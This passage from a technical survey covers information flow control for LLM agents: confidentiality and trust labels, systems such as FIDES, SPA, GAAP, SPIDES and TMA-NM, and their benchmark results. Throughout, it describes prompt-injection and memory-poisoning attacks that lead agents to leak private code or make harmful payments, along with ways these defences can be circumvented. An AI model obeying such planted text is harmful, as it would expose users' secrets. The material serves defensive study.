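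Every call passes its own check, yet a description of private code ends up in a public comment. The source is `read_file` and the sink is `post_comment`. The text loses its label between them, when it comes back from the note store. No attacker is involved, and both requests are reasonable. A stricter rule for S wouldn't help, because nothing marked private entered Tuesday's session. The fix is to store the label with the note and restore it when the assistant reads the note.

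### What each tool may read and write

The labelled agent loop in FIDES covers this case. For each tool f, Costa and colleagues define R(f), the stores that f may read, and W(f), the stores that it may write to. Each store x has a current label τ(x). As in the previous section, the result of a call to f gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and every store in R(f). The loop also gives this label, ℓ′, to everything the tool may have written:

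τ(x) := ℓ′ for every x in W(f).

In the example, W(`save_note`) and R(`read_note`) both contain the note store. Monday's call sets τ(notes) to private, so Tuesday's `read_note` returns a private result and the program refuses the comment. This works only if the program keeps τ between sessions. If it starts each session with fresh labels, the note can leak again.

One missing entry can break the guarantee. Suppose `translate` stores past translations to reuse phrases, and the developer lists this translation memory in R(`translate`) but omits it from W(`translate`). On Monday, the assistant translates a private design document. The memory now contains private phrases, but its label is still public. On Tuesday, the assistant translates a public reply, and `translate` reuses a phrase from the document. The program joins the memory's label to the result, but that label is public, so the reply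 can be sent.

A store that drops labels causes the same leak even if both lists are complete. For example, the team might restore its notes from a backup that contains only the notes' text.

The rule replaces the old label of x, which is correct if the tool overwrites everything in x, but `save_note` adds a note and keeps the others. If the assistant saves a harmless note from a public session on Wednesday, τ(notes) falls to public while Monday's private note is still there. The developer can prevent this by including the note store in R(`save_note`), because the store's new contents depend partly on its old ones. The join then includes the old label. The same fix works for a tool that only sometimes overwrites a store.

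With this correction, τ(notes) can only rise, so a single private note causes every note to be treated as private. This is label creep again, but it now persists after the session ends. Giving each note its own label avoids this, because the program then treats each note as a separate store.

### Ceilings for stores that others read

People and programs that never check labels may also read a store. In that case, the store's ceiling has to protect the data. A store x with ceiling c(x) may contain anything up to that level. If k(r) is the highest label that a reader r may see, the team needs

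c(x) ⊑ k(r) for every reader r.

With reader sets, this means that the ceiling must include everyone who can open the store.

A reader can also be an automatic process. Suppose a nightly job publishes all notes tagged "changelog" on the project's website. Whatever the job copies becomes public, so k(job) is public, and a private ceiling on `save_note` is too high. The team could make the job check labels, or put changelog notes in a separate store with a public ceiling. If the job copies notes to a second store and another job publishes them from there, the first store's ceiling must still be public. Other sinks that republish include mailing lists with public archives and private repositories with public mirrors.

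The agent is one of the readers too. If `read_note` gives every result the same fixed label, that label must be at least as high as the store's ceiling:

c(`save_note`) ⊑ ℓ(`read_note`).

In the Monday and Tuesday example, the ceiling is private and the label is public, so the condition fails. A program could check this when the team sets up the tools. Labeling `read_note` private fixes the leak without storing any labels, but harmless notes then come back as private too.

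Finding all the readers is difficult, and they can change without notice. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may begin forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. They propose effect contracts, which describe what a tool may access, what it sends and to whom, and what it changes. A program can check the contract against the approved policy before running the tool. A contract that omits a recipient has the same weakness as an incomplete W(f).

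### SPA: labelled results and plans checked in advance

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that keeps labels from one request to the next. For each request, a language model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can contain only six kinds of step: retrieving a saved result, calling a tool, having a quarantined model process text, showing something to the user, branching, and looping. The program traces labels through the plan and rejects the whole plan if any tool call would break a rule. It doesn't return rejected plans to the model for revision, so an attacker can't use repeated attempts to find a plan that passes.

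Each tool f has a value C_in(f), the highest confidentiality label it may receive. This is a confidentiality ceiling under another name. Each tool also has a fixed output label, which the program joins with its input labels.

After a successful run, SPA saves each result's value, label, and description. The model that writes the next plan sees only the description. If the plan uses the saved result, the program loads the value with its saved label during execution. In the repository assistant, Tuesday's model would have the description of the note about the bug, but a plan to publish the note would fail before the first call. The description is fairly safe because the model wrote it before the tools returned anything.

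Checking in advance has a disadvantage for sources with mixed contents. The program needs a label for `read_file` before the choice of file is known, so it can't label each result separately.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with OpenAI's small gpt-5.4-nano model on AgentDojo and AgentDojo-MQ. They made AgentDojo-MQ by splitting each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests.

| Benchmark | Tasks completed, label checks off | Label checks on | Attacks that succeeded, label checks off | Label checks on |
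|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Many tasks are lost with the checks on, which Girrens and Wang attribute mainly to trust labels, because many ordinary tasks use untrusted tool results in protected actions. Enforcing only confidentiality would probably lose fewer tasks. In AgentDojo-MQ, two of the successes with checks on were runs in which SPA had already rejected the plan, and these may account for the entire 0.2%.

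The attack figures are weak evidence about the label checks, because planning in advance had already stopped almost all attacks, and even weaker evidence about stored data. When Girrens and Wang turned the checks off and showed saved values directly to the planning model, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded, and they acknowledge that the attack is a weak test of delayed injections. The more useful result is that hiding the values from the planning model did little harm. With label checks on, later plans retrieved the right saved result in 89.9% of the cases where one existed, or 73.4% if missing results count as failures.

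### GAAP: a record of what went where

SPA controls its own store, but an agent that writes to a remote database or an airline's website can't attach a label that the other side will keep. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) partly solves this problem with GAAP, which keeps the record on the user's side.

GAAP tracks individual items, such as a passport number or a particular file, instead of levels of secrecy. The model writes a program for each task, and GAAP analyses which items may flow into each outside call. Each permission from the user covers one item and one recipient. If a call would send an item to a new recipient, GAAP prompts the user and stores the answer.

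It also writes every disclosure to a log. If D(e) is the set of items that GAAP has ever sent to an outside party e, each new call adds to it:

D(e) := D(e) ∪ {items in the call}.

GAAP treats anything that comes back from an outside party e as possibly containing any item in D(e). This is the corrected rule for adding to a store, with the outside party as the store and the union of items as the join. If one task writes the user's social security number to a file and a later task reads the file, GAAP marks the contents as possibly containing that number.

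D(e) can grow large, so trusted annotations narrow it. They can specify that a food delivery service may return the list of dishes but never the password. They also identify the recipient of a call. Without them, GAAP would have to ask whether the user wants to share all files with everyone reachable by email. Because GAAP trusts the annotations, a wrong one can remove a mark that should stay. Stanley and colleagues hope that an open-source community will check the annotations.

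GAAP was tested against three attacks planted in 20 tasks, with GPT-5 as the model. One attack told the agent to send the user's social security number in place of a phone number. The digits look harmless in an email, and both a model acting as judge and Conseca, a defence with model-written policies, let every applicable case through. GAAP stopped them all because it tracks where the digits came from. It also stopped the other two attacks in every task. An unprotected agent leaked data in 75% of tasks under one of these two attacks and in all applicable tasks under the other.

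None of these attacks involves data that leaves in one task and returns in another. Stanley and colleagues demonstrate this save-and-read-back case once. The user had earlier allowed GAAP to copy a secret file into a remote database, and later asked the agent to email results from that database to an outsider. GAAP found the old disclosure in its log and correctly prompted the user to decide whether to share the secret file with the outsider. The prompt is a useful reminder for a user who has forgotten the upload, but that user can still approve the email by mistake.

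| | Unprotected agent | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, GAAP's own suite | 81.0% | 76.0% |
| Tasks completed, AgentDojo | 80.1% | 64.6% |
| Cost of one run of the suite | $0.67 | $0.52 |

Tasks took 13% longer on average. The main burden falls on the user, who had to answer 39 prompts over the 20 tasks, or 58 if GAAP discarded its permissions after each task. The log can grow without limit, and Stanley and colleagues offer only suggestions for shortening it.

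Remembered permissions also carry a risk, because GAAP identifies a file by its path. If the user permits sharing a file with a client and somebody later adds passwords to it outside GAAP, the old permission still applies. Users can avoid this by allowing a disclosure just once, but they will then get more prompts.

### Long-term memory

Many agents also have a memory, in which a model stores facts and preferences in its own words for later sessions. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three routes by which text planted in such a memory can gain trust that it shouldn't have. Two of them have a direct equivalent for secrets.

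| Route | How untrusted text gains trust | How private text would lose its label |
|---|---|---|
| Summary by the agent | The agent rewrites a web page as its own note | The agent rewrites a private file as its own note |
| Echo from a trusted tool | A trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied | A tool labelled public returns private text that the agent passed to it |
| False agreement | Several planted items look like independent confirmation | No direct equivalent |

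The problem of false agreement among sources doesn't apply to confidentiality, because a secret remains secret however many sources repeat it. The closest danger would be a rule that releases private text once the same text appears in public, since an outsider could post several guesses and see which one the agent repeats.

Louck's defence, TMA-NM, records the origin of each memory when the agent writes it. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, however a model rewords it. A tool's result inherits the lowest trust level of its inputs. Like ARM's provenance graph, TMA-NM could also track secrecy.

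The exceptions need more changes. TMA-NM lets untrusted information drive an action if two independent trusted parties confirm it. That makes sense for a supplier's bank account, but two colleagues don't gain the right to publish Priya's sales figures by agreeing to do it. Louck's other exception, the user's approval, is a better model because it works only once and only for the exact action shown, so changing the recipient afterwards cancels it. An approval to release a secret could be tied to the exact text and recipient in the same way.

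In tests on eight models, 68% of attempts to launder planted text succeeded against a defence that scores the content of memories, and 47% against one that records which memory came from which. None succeeded against TMA-NM. A baseline modelled partly on FIDES also let through 68%, but Louck assumes that such a system treats its memory as clean at the start of each session. FIDES should do better if its τ persists between sessions.

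The test most relevant to secrecy used Mem0, a memory product that has a model rewrite and merge what it stores. Planted memories caused harmful actions in 50% of episodes without a defence and in none with the TMA-NM defence, which blocked no additional legitimate actions. TMA-NM keeps each memory's origin in a separate record that Mem0 can't change, so the origins survived the rewriting. Confidentiality labels could be stored in the same record, and a merged memory would take the join of its sources' labels, as a compacted summary does.

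TMA-NM would not stop the leak in the repository assistant. It allows any action that no untrusted memory has influenced, and the note about the bug comes from the team's own code.

### Handing work to another agent

The repository assistant might ask a second agent, which can publish on the project's website, to write the release notes. If the request contains details of private code and arrives as plain text, the second agent starts with S at public and may publish them. The source is again `read_file`, the text loses its label in the message, and the sink is the second agent's publishing tool.

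The message therefore has to carry a label as well as the text. Anything the first model wrote gets that model's session label, while a value it passed on without reading, such as one of FIDES's hidden variables, keeps its own label. Including identifiers for the original sources also helps, because the second agent's approval prompts can then list them. The receiving program joins the message's label with its own S, and its reply carries the join of the labels on the request and on everything the second agent read.

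The program around the sending agent, not the model, should attach the label, and the receiver must be able to verify that the label came from that program. Louck's defence determines the origin of data only from the channel it arrives on, never from the text. A connection on which both sides authenticate themselves, or signed responses, can prove the channel's identity. A signature proves who attached a label, but the label can still be wrong.

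Passing a message through several agents adds another risk, because an agent in the middle may lose nothing if someone else's data leaks. Zhou and Zhang describe signed credentials that limit what a delegated agent may do. Each further agent can narrow those permissions but not widen them. Labels could work similarly, letting each agent add restrictions but not remove them. An agent could still copy the text into a new message without the label, so the receiver should treat unlabelled messages as secret.

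A correct label can also lose its meaning when it passes between systems. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential made from it only gives the agent permission to send mail. The mail service correctly accepts the credential and would deliver anything to anyone. The same could happen to a label such as `private`, which one company may use for a single team and another for all its staff. Reader sets translate more reliably, as long as both systems identify people the same way.

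*SafeFlow* tests how much it matters to pass risk labels between agents. Its system copies the labels along with every delegation, message, rewrite and summary. In one experiment, when only three of the seven labels could cross between agents, the share of successful attacks rose from 12.7% to 22.8%, and agents completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks.

Another experiment varied how much of the workflow history the defence could use. It connected the protected source to the risky action in 63.5% of harmful workflows when given only the current step, and in 89.2% when given everything upstream. It still missed about one path in ten, even though the workflows had only three to ten steps. When links are missing from the record, the defence can't connect the events. The extra work took 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds per harmful workflow. Since a model assigns the initial labels, it would be safer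 for a confidentiality ceiling to use labels that the sources themselves attach and let *SafeFlow*'s graph carry them.

According to Zhou and Zhang, multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions and tool data between agents through separate channels, so the data never appears among the receiving planner's instructions. This addresses planted text but doesn't by itself keep a secret from being published. The data channel would, however, be a convenient place for confidentiality labels.

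### Services that ignore labels

An outside service may accept private text, ignore any label on it and show it to people the team doesn't know, so the last reliable check is the ceiling on the call that sends the text.

A log like GAAP's helps if the text later returns to the same user's agent from the same service. The log has no entry if the user uploaded the text by hand, or if the agent reads it from a second service that got it from the first. To cover these cases, GAAP marks every result with the call that produced it, unless an annotation declares the result free of private data. The user still gets a prompt before the agent passes the result on, but the prompt can't identify the original secret. A colleague's agent with no access to the log gets no warning.

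The team also can't take the text back. As Zhou and Zhang note, revoking access can prevent future reads but can't recall what a recipient already has. If a service only needs to store text, the program can avoid this problem by sending an encrypted copy and keeping the key and the label locally. A translation service has to read what it translates, so for private files the team needs one it trusts with the contents.

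## Checking secrecy and trust together

A confidentiality ceiling on `post_comment` keeps private text out of public comments, but an outsider can harm the team without exposing a secret. They could plant an issue that gets the repository assistant to post insults or fill the team's notes with false information, without any call exceeding its ceiling. Two-way flow control checks both that secrets don't reach people who may not read them and that untrusted content doesn't steer the agent's actions.

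Checking secrecy and trust together is also called bidirectional information flow control, but neither term is standard. Girrens and Wang describe secrecy and trust as two complementary forms of information flow control, and Microsoft's researchers treat them as two policies on tool calls. "Bidirectional" can also describe a connection that carries data both ways, which is a different meaning.

### Two policies for one call

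Let S be the session's confidentiality label, as before, and let I be its trust label. I starts at trusted (T) and becomes untrusted (U) once the model reads anything an outsider could have written. For a call with arguments a₁ to aₙ, write ℓ(a) for the confidentiality label of an argument and i(a) for its trust label. The trust policy holds if nothing untrusted influenced the call:

I ⊔ i(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ i(aₙ) = T.

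The secrecy policy holds if every recipient may read the data, which is the familiar comparison with the sink's ceiling c:

S ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) ⊑ c.

A program can enforce only the secrecy policy, enforce only the trust policy, require both, or accept a call that satisfies either. The four options give these results for a public comment that the model writes itself.

| What the assistant has read | Context | Secrecy only | Trust only | Both | Either |
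|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the team's request | trusted, public | run | run | run | run |
| a private file | trusted, private | refuse | run | refuse | run |
| a public issue | untrusted, public | run | refuse | refuse | run |
| a public issue and a private file | untrusted, private | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The GitHub leak belongs in the last row, so any of the four rules would have stopped it, but the rules differ in what else they stop. Costa and colleagues point out that the secrecy policy alone doesn't prevent prompt injection. It does limit the damage, because a hijacked agent can't send data to people who aren't allowed to read it. The trust policy alone lets the assistant publish a private file whenever no outsider was involved, and it also stops the assistant from answering issues.

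Requiring both checks to pass gives the strongest guarantee but permits only the first row. The assistant then can't comment after reading an issue or private code, so it is not much use to a software team. If passing either check is enough, only the last row is refused.

### Robust declassification

Under the "either" rule, the program accepts a call if it satisfies at least one of the two policies, secrecy or trust. A call that breaks the secrecy policy counts as releasing a secret, so the program accepts it only if it satisfies the trust policy. The rule therefore enforces robust declassification, the principle that a secret may be released only if no attacker influenced the decision to release it.

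Costa and colleagues use the term for the trust policy without the secrecy policy, while Kolluri and colleagues use it for the "either" rule. Both rules satisfy the principle. The trust policy alone also blocks comments that contain no secret, so the "either" rule is better for a tool that only sends data. Kolluri and colleagues use the "either" rule for such tools and the trust policy for consequential actions, such as changing or deleting something.

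The "either" rule keeps agents useful because people often want to share private data. A team member may ask the assistant to post a bug description from a private file as a public comment. A strict public ceiling would block the comment, but the "either" rule allows it if the session has read nothing untrusted. The rule also removes some label creep, since a private read in the morning no longer blocks every public comment in the afternoon. It doesn't help if the afternoon's task is to answer an issue, because reading the issue makes the already private session untrusted as well. The assistant would then need a new session or hidden variables.

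When an agent uses hidden variables, the trust policy has to cover the text of a message as well as the decision to send it. Costa and colleagues mention a looser version for messaging tools, in which the call and the recipient must be trusted but the message may draw on untrusted content. This suits an agent that sends summaries of web pages. But suppose the repository assistant hides an issue and a private file in variables and asks a quarantined model to write a reply. Text planted in the issue could get that model to include private code. The planning model has read neither item, so its decision to call `post_comment` is trusted, and the looser version combined with the "either" rule would publish the code. A trust policy that also covers the message would block the reply because it is labeled untrusted.

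### Mistakes in a trusted session

Costa and colleagues argue that when a call breaks the secrecy policy in a trusted context, the program can treat the release as intentional. This is the weakest step in the case for the "either" rule, because even without an attacker, a model can mistakenly release data that the user wanted kept secret. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* cites several earlier studies in which agents overshared during routine tasks.

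Suppose a team member describes a customer's question in their own words and asks the assistant to check the code and post an answer. The assistant reads a private file and posts an answer that quotes ten lines of private code it didn't need. The source is `read_file` and the sink is `post_comment`. The text keeps its private label, but the rule still allows the call because the session is trusted.

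A confidentiality ceiling under the "either" rule is therefore a defence against attackers and not against accidents. A team that worries about both can limit the exception to moderately sensitive data and run a call only if

S ⊑ c, or I = T and S ⊑ private.

This assumes the arguments' labels are already included in S and I. As with the similar limit on the content checker, a session that has read `user_identity` data gets no exceptions. For ordinary private code, the program could ask the user to confirm a release in a trusted session. That is somewhat less convenient, but no outsider has shaped the request the user sees.

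### Endorsement

Trust labels gradually rise, just as confidentiality labels do, so agents need a way to lower them. Endorsement means deliberately marking untrusted data as trusted, for example after a team member has read an issue and found nothing suspicious. Endorsement must not change the confidentiality label. A password that a colleague wrote is trustworthy but still secret, and checking a text for planted instructions does not show who may read it.

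Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, build this separation into the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Its programs can send prompts to a model, run the model in a separate copy of the conversation, and execute code that the model writes. Every value carries a label made of two possible marks, untrusted and secret. An unmarked value is trusted and public. To endorse a value, a program names a target label, and the result gets

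ℓ(result) = pc ⊔ (trust part of the target, secrecy part of the value).

The term pc, short for program counter, is the label of the data that led the program to this step. If a program endorses a value only when an email contains a certain word, pc is untrusted. The formula takes the secrecy part from the value itself, so the target can't lower it. Garby and colleagues test the rule on six small examples.

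| Example | Result |
|---|---|
| Endorse an untrusted value | the value has no marks |
| Endorse the secret string "password" | it is still secret |
| Endorse a value in a step reached through untrusted data | it is still untrusted |
| Endorse a value and calculate with it | the answer is the same as before |
| Give a target that isn't a label | the program reports an error |
| Check an untrusted value, endorse it and check again | the check fails, then passes |

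The second example keeps secrecy and trust as separate axes. The third prevents attackers from endorsing their own text. If planted text gets a model to write code that includes an endorsement, that code runs with an untrusted pc, so the endorsement has no effect.

Garby and colleagues also prove that no endorsement, and no choice of untrusted input, can cause secrets to leak to public outputs. A proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof, checked the theorem. The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that run generated code. A secret may still affect whether a program finishes. The guarantee also depends on the developer labeling the sources correctly and putting checks at the sinks.

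#### Chains of endorsements

An attacker can get around the pc rule if an earlier step has already endorsed their text by mistake. Code generated from that text then runs as trusted, so its own endorsements succeed. Garby and colleagues suggest a third mark, "endorsed", which a value gets when a program endorses it and keeps permanently. A restricted version of endorsement refuses any value that already carries the mark, which stops this attack.

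The mark could also solve a problem with the "either" rule, under which trust decides whether a secret may leave. Suppose the assistant has read an issue and a private file, and a team member endorses the issue so that the assistant can work on a fix. The session is still private but now counts as trusted, so the assistant may publish private code even though no confidentiality label has changed. If the team member overlooked a planted instruction, the GitHub leak is possible again.

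Kolluri and colleagues' agent, PRUDENTIA, combines user endorsement with the "either" rule, so it may be vulnerable to this. It doesn't offer declassification, but endorsement can have a similar effect. With the third mark, the program could accept endorsed data for ordinary actions but release a secret only when relying on data that nobody has had to endorse.

#### What endorsement costs in practice

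Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in the calculus, RANDORI, and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Its planning model writes the code for a task, including any endorsements, before it sees untrusted data. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. But for two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the planned code could never have made the calls the attacker needed. The other third is a better test of the labels, and attacks succeeded in 2 of those 423 runs.

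In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced with another payment request. Without endorsement, the program blocks this attack, but it also blocks the same task when the file is genuine. Garby and colleagues ran two models with and without endorsement, and removing it lowered the number of completed tasks from 36 to 30 of 48 for one and from 31 to 26 of 48 for the other. These samples are small, and the results concern trust more than secrecy.

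Limiting endorsement to a short list of permitted values reduces the risk, much as the restricted formats in FIDES limit leaks. However, *APPA* (2026), which presents another labelling system for agents, points out that a hijacked helper agent can still pick a false value from the list. A list also doesn't help with account numbers, which have too many possible values, so the user has to decide whether the file is a reasonable source for them.

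### SPIDES: websites as recipients

Browser agents make both policies harder to apply. A web page may contain the operator's text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card details, all from the same address. The tools are also very general, and a click may open a link or delete an account. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts the FIDES approach to this setting.

The user keeps a list of websites whose operators they trust, and SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only on these sites. The operators label parts of each page as trusted or untrusted and list who may read them, choosing from the user and individual websites. Saved card details, for example, might have the reader set {user, shop.com}. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public. Like FIDES, it hides page elements in variables if reading them would restrict the session further.

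The policy for each browser tool depends on what the tool can do and which site it affects.

| Action | Policy |
|---|---|
| Read a page | always run |
| Fill in a form without submitting it, on any site | either |
| Click, open a page or submit a form on an untrusted site | either |
| Click, open a page or submit a form on a trusted site | trust |
| Run code in the browser | always refuse |

SPIDES prompts the user to approve calls that fail the trust or "either" policy. The paper's introduction suggests that every transfer must go to a site permitted to read the data, but no tool in the policy table requires both policies. In a session without untrusted content, SPIDES therefore lets the agent type private data into any site's form.

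#### Attack results

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, an artificial web of 28 sites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Half the attacks tried to leak private data and half tried to cause a harmful action. In 50 of the 56 attacks, once the planted instruction reached the main model, the test replaced the model's next calls with the attacker's, so the results for these attacks don't depend on how well a model resists planted text. In the other six, the attacker supplied false data that the agent needed for its task.

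No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models. Against SOPGuard, a defence that requests approval when data moves between sites, 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded, depending on the model. Against UCM, which hides untrusted text but doesn't track labels afterwards, 4.6% to 6.8% succeeded, and all of these attacks used false data.

The perfect score depends on a simulated user who always approved honest requests and rejected those the attacker had influenced. No attack in the test got past the policies unnoticed, but a real user might have approved some of the attacks.

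The trust policy can also stop a leak that the secrecy policy permits. In one attack, a direct message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard allowed this in all 25 runs because the data never left the site. The secrecy policy in SPIDES also permits it, since the site is authorized to read the address and SPIDES can't distinguish a private settings page from a public profile. But saving the profile requires a click on a trusted site, and the trust policy blocks that click after the agent has read the message, so SPIDES stopped all 25 attempts. If the agent made the same mistake without having read anything untrusted, both policies would allow it.

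#### Tasks and approvals

The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed, combining separate results for tasks that required the agent to act on hidden data and tasks that didn't.

| Model | No defence | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

SPIDES reduced task completion by 5 to 11 percentage points with three of the models. Completion rose with Opus 5.5, partly because hiding text from the model happened to avoid some refusals. Anthropic's safety filters refused some tasks when the model saw passwords or phishing messages.

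SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. That is a noticeable burden, but SOPGuard requests fewer approvals because it permits many of the attacks. Zverev and colleagues also compared the defences after adding enough approvals to give all of them the same guarantees. With up to eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM on every model. When the agent had to copy a product's name from one site to another, SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs and SPIDES in four.

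The extra model calls roughly doubled the cost, from $0.17–0.66 to an estimated $0.37–1.42 per task. A bigger obstacle is that website operators have to add the labels. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the descriptions that many sites already provide for screen readers, but operators have a clearer reason to help blind visitors than to label every private element for somebody else's browser agent.

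### When both checks pass

Some leaks get through even if the program requires both policies. In these examples the session has read nothing untrusted.

| | Mislabelled secret | Wrong recipient list | Bad approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | `read_file` | `read_file` | `read_file` |
| What goes wrong | the file arrives labelled public | the list for the note store omits a contractor | a user approves a comment containing private code |
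| Sink | `post_comment` | `save_note` | `post_comment` |
| Repair | correct the label and use `private` as the default | look up the current readers before each call | show the exact text, sources and recipients |

If a secret is mislabelled as public, the program treats the session as trusted and public. This is the first row of the truth table, where every rule allows the call. SPIDES has this weakness because it treats unlabelled elements on trusted sites as trusted and public, so neither policy protects a page of medical results that an operator forgets to label. SPIDES also treats private data as public on any site the user leaves off the list of trusted sites, and if the user lists a malicious site, its operator can mark planted text as trusted.

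A wrong recipient list defeats the secrecy policy even if every label on the data is correct, and the trust policy doesn't help because no attacker is involved. *Agent libOS* (2026) presents a system for running long-lived agents. The system keeps a central register of trusted recipients and ties each exceptional release to one exact text, one sink and the current version of the register, so an old permission should lapse when the register changes. It doesn't control what a recipient does with the data afterwards.

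An approval can override both policies, and in an untrusted session it also weakens robust declassification. Planted text may have influenced which file the assistant read, what it wrote and how it explained the comment to the user, so the user may be relying partly on material an attacker helped write. The approval prompt should therefore leave out the model's explanation of why the release is harmless.

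## Leaks that labels on data do not see

A confidentiality label follows data as tools copy, translate or summarize it, but the repository assistant can also reveal something about private code through its decisions. Suppose the team has written two public replies, one confirming a bug and one saying the team can't reproduce it. Neither contains private text, but if the assistant reads the code before choosing between them, anyone who sees the reply can infer whether the bug is there. This is an implicit flow, whereas a copied or translated passage is an explicit one. The list-tidying attack on FlowSeal also relied on an implicit flow, because the agent revealed the true entries by leaving them in place.

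### Two definitions of secrecy

The strictest definition of secrecy is noninterference, which means that changing the secrets changes nothing an outsider can see. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if two versions of the stored data differ only in their secrets. Noninterference then requires:

if d₁ =_L d₂, outsiders see the same thing from a run on d₁ as from a run on d₂.

For the assistant, this means that the team could replace a private file with a completely different one, repeat the same request, and get the same public comments. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs may differ even when the file stays the same. Garby and colleagues therefore require that a secret not change the probability of any public output. Costa and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the model as deterministic.

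Explicit secrecy is weaker. It takes the sequence of actions from one run as fixed and considers only whether the public effects of those actions depend on the secret. If g describes the effect of that sequence on the stored data, the requirement is:

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

With a different secret, the agent might have taken a different sequence of actions, but this definition ignores that possibility.

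| What the assistant does after reading private code | Explicit secrecy | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a translated passage from the code | violated | violated |
| Posts one of two prepared replies, depending on the code | satisfied | violated |
| Posts the same acknowledgement whatever the code contains | satisfied | satisfied |

### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy for confidentiality in FIDES. A revised version of their paper also claims noninterference for trust, meaning that untrusted text can't affect which protected actions the agent takes. Kolluri and colleagues add the usual condition that the labels and policies must be correct. The theorem also covers only one agent loop, as Garby and colleagues point out. The loop's tools may vary, but its control structure is fixed.

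The guarantees may differ because the two policies in FIDES check different labels. The trust policy checks the label of the decision to make a call as well as the labels of the arguments. The secrecy policy checks only the labels of the arguments that carry information out. Suppose FIDES has hidden two public issues in variables because strangers wrote them. The model then inspects private code and posts a comment quoting whichever issue describes a real bug. The quoted text passes the secrecy policy because its label is public, even though the choice of issue depended on private code. Adding the session label S to the secrecy check, as in the previous section's formula, would stop this.

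The weaker guarantee for secrets is deliberate. Costa and colleagues argue that noninterference would essentially forbid every public write after any secret read. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a data-tracking system for Android phones, also provide only explicit secrecy.

A strict session ceiling enforces almost exactly a ban on public writes after secret reads. It blocks even the harmless acknowledgement in the last row of the table, because the program can't determine whether the model would have posted it without reading the secret. *Types for Information Flow Control* (2018) describes a close counterpart in programming-language research. These systems keep an upper bound on the confidentiality of everything a computation has depended on so far, and let the computation write only to places at least that secret.

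Finer labels make agents more useful partly by allowing some implicit flows, though not every gain requires them. If the assistant saves a private document through a variable and then comments that the team is working on an issue, the document's contents do not influence the comment. But if the model can see how many variables a search returned, or whether a call failed, its next public action may depend on a secret it never read.

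### Program-counter labels

In an ordinary program, the choice between two actions is visible in the code, usually as an `if` statement. A program-counter label, the pc of the previous section, marks everything the program does because of that choice. If the condition depends on private data, every action inside the branch is private. For a sink with ceiling c, the check becomes

pc ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) ⊑ c.

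For the two prepared replies, the arguments are public but pc is private, so the program refuses the comment.

Even in ordinary code, these labels are easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues examine CaMeL, a system in which a model writes code for each task and an interpreter tracks labels while running it. CaMeL correctly blocks an email that depends on whether a customer's balance exceeds a threshold. But it can miss a leak through a branch that the code doesn't take. Suppose the code changes a public flag only if the balance is low. If the balance is low, the change makes the flag private. If the balance is high, the flag stays public, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. The source is the account, the label is lost at the skipped branch, and the sink is any public call that depends on the flag. This problem is decades old, and Garby and colleagues trace the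 example to Fenton and Denning.

The flag's label also depends on the secret, so anyone who learns the label, or notices which calls the program blocks because of it, learns something about the balance. To prevent this, the program would have to check both branches in advance and label the flag private whichever one runs.

SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, is well placed to do this because it checks the whole plan in advance and can follow labels through both sides of a branch. It decides before the tools return anything, so its decision can't depend on their results. The planning model also has no access to the labels of stored results, so it can't get information from those labels.

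Most agents choose their next step inside the model, where there is no `if` statement to inspect. Chinaei considers full tracking of implicit flows impractical for this reason. If we can't tell what influenced the choice, the only safe value for pc is the join of the labels on everything the model has read. That join is S, so the check becomes the strict session ceiling again.

The program can avoid this leak by running the model again without the private data, as in the method of Siddiqui and colleagues. The second run's comment can't depend on the private file, provided the program discards the first run's choice of action as well as its text, and doesn't let the first run decide whether the second takes place. This wouldn't work for the two prepared replies, because choosing correctly between them requires the private code.

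### Refusals as information

A refused call returns no data, so a program that labels tool results has nothing to label. But the model still receives the refusal. Chinaei describes an attack called causality laundering, in which an agent tries a protected action, is refused, and passes on what the refusal reveals through a later call that looks harmless. If an agent tries to read an employee's salary record, for example, the refusal suggests that the record exists and is protected, and any reason given may also reveal what kind of data it contains.

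Suppose the repository assistant isn't allowed to open a folder of confidential contracts. Planted text gets it to request a particular file there, and the program replies "access denied" rather than "file not found", which reveals that the file exists. The refusal has no label, so S is still public and the assistant can post a comment saying that the file exists. If the file is named after a company the team's employer hopes to buy, its existence may be the most important secret in the folder. The source is the folder, and the sink is `post_comment`.

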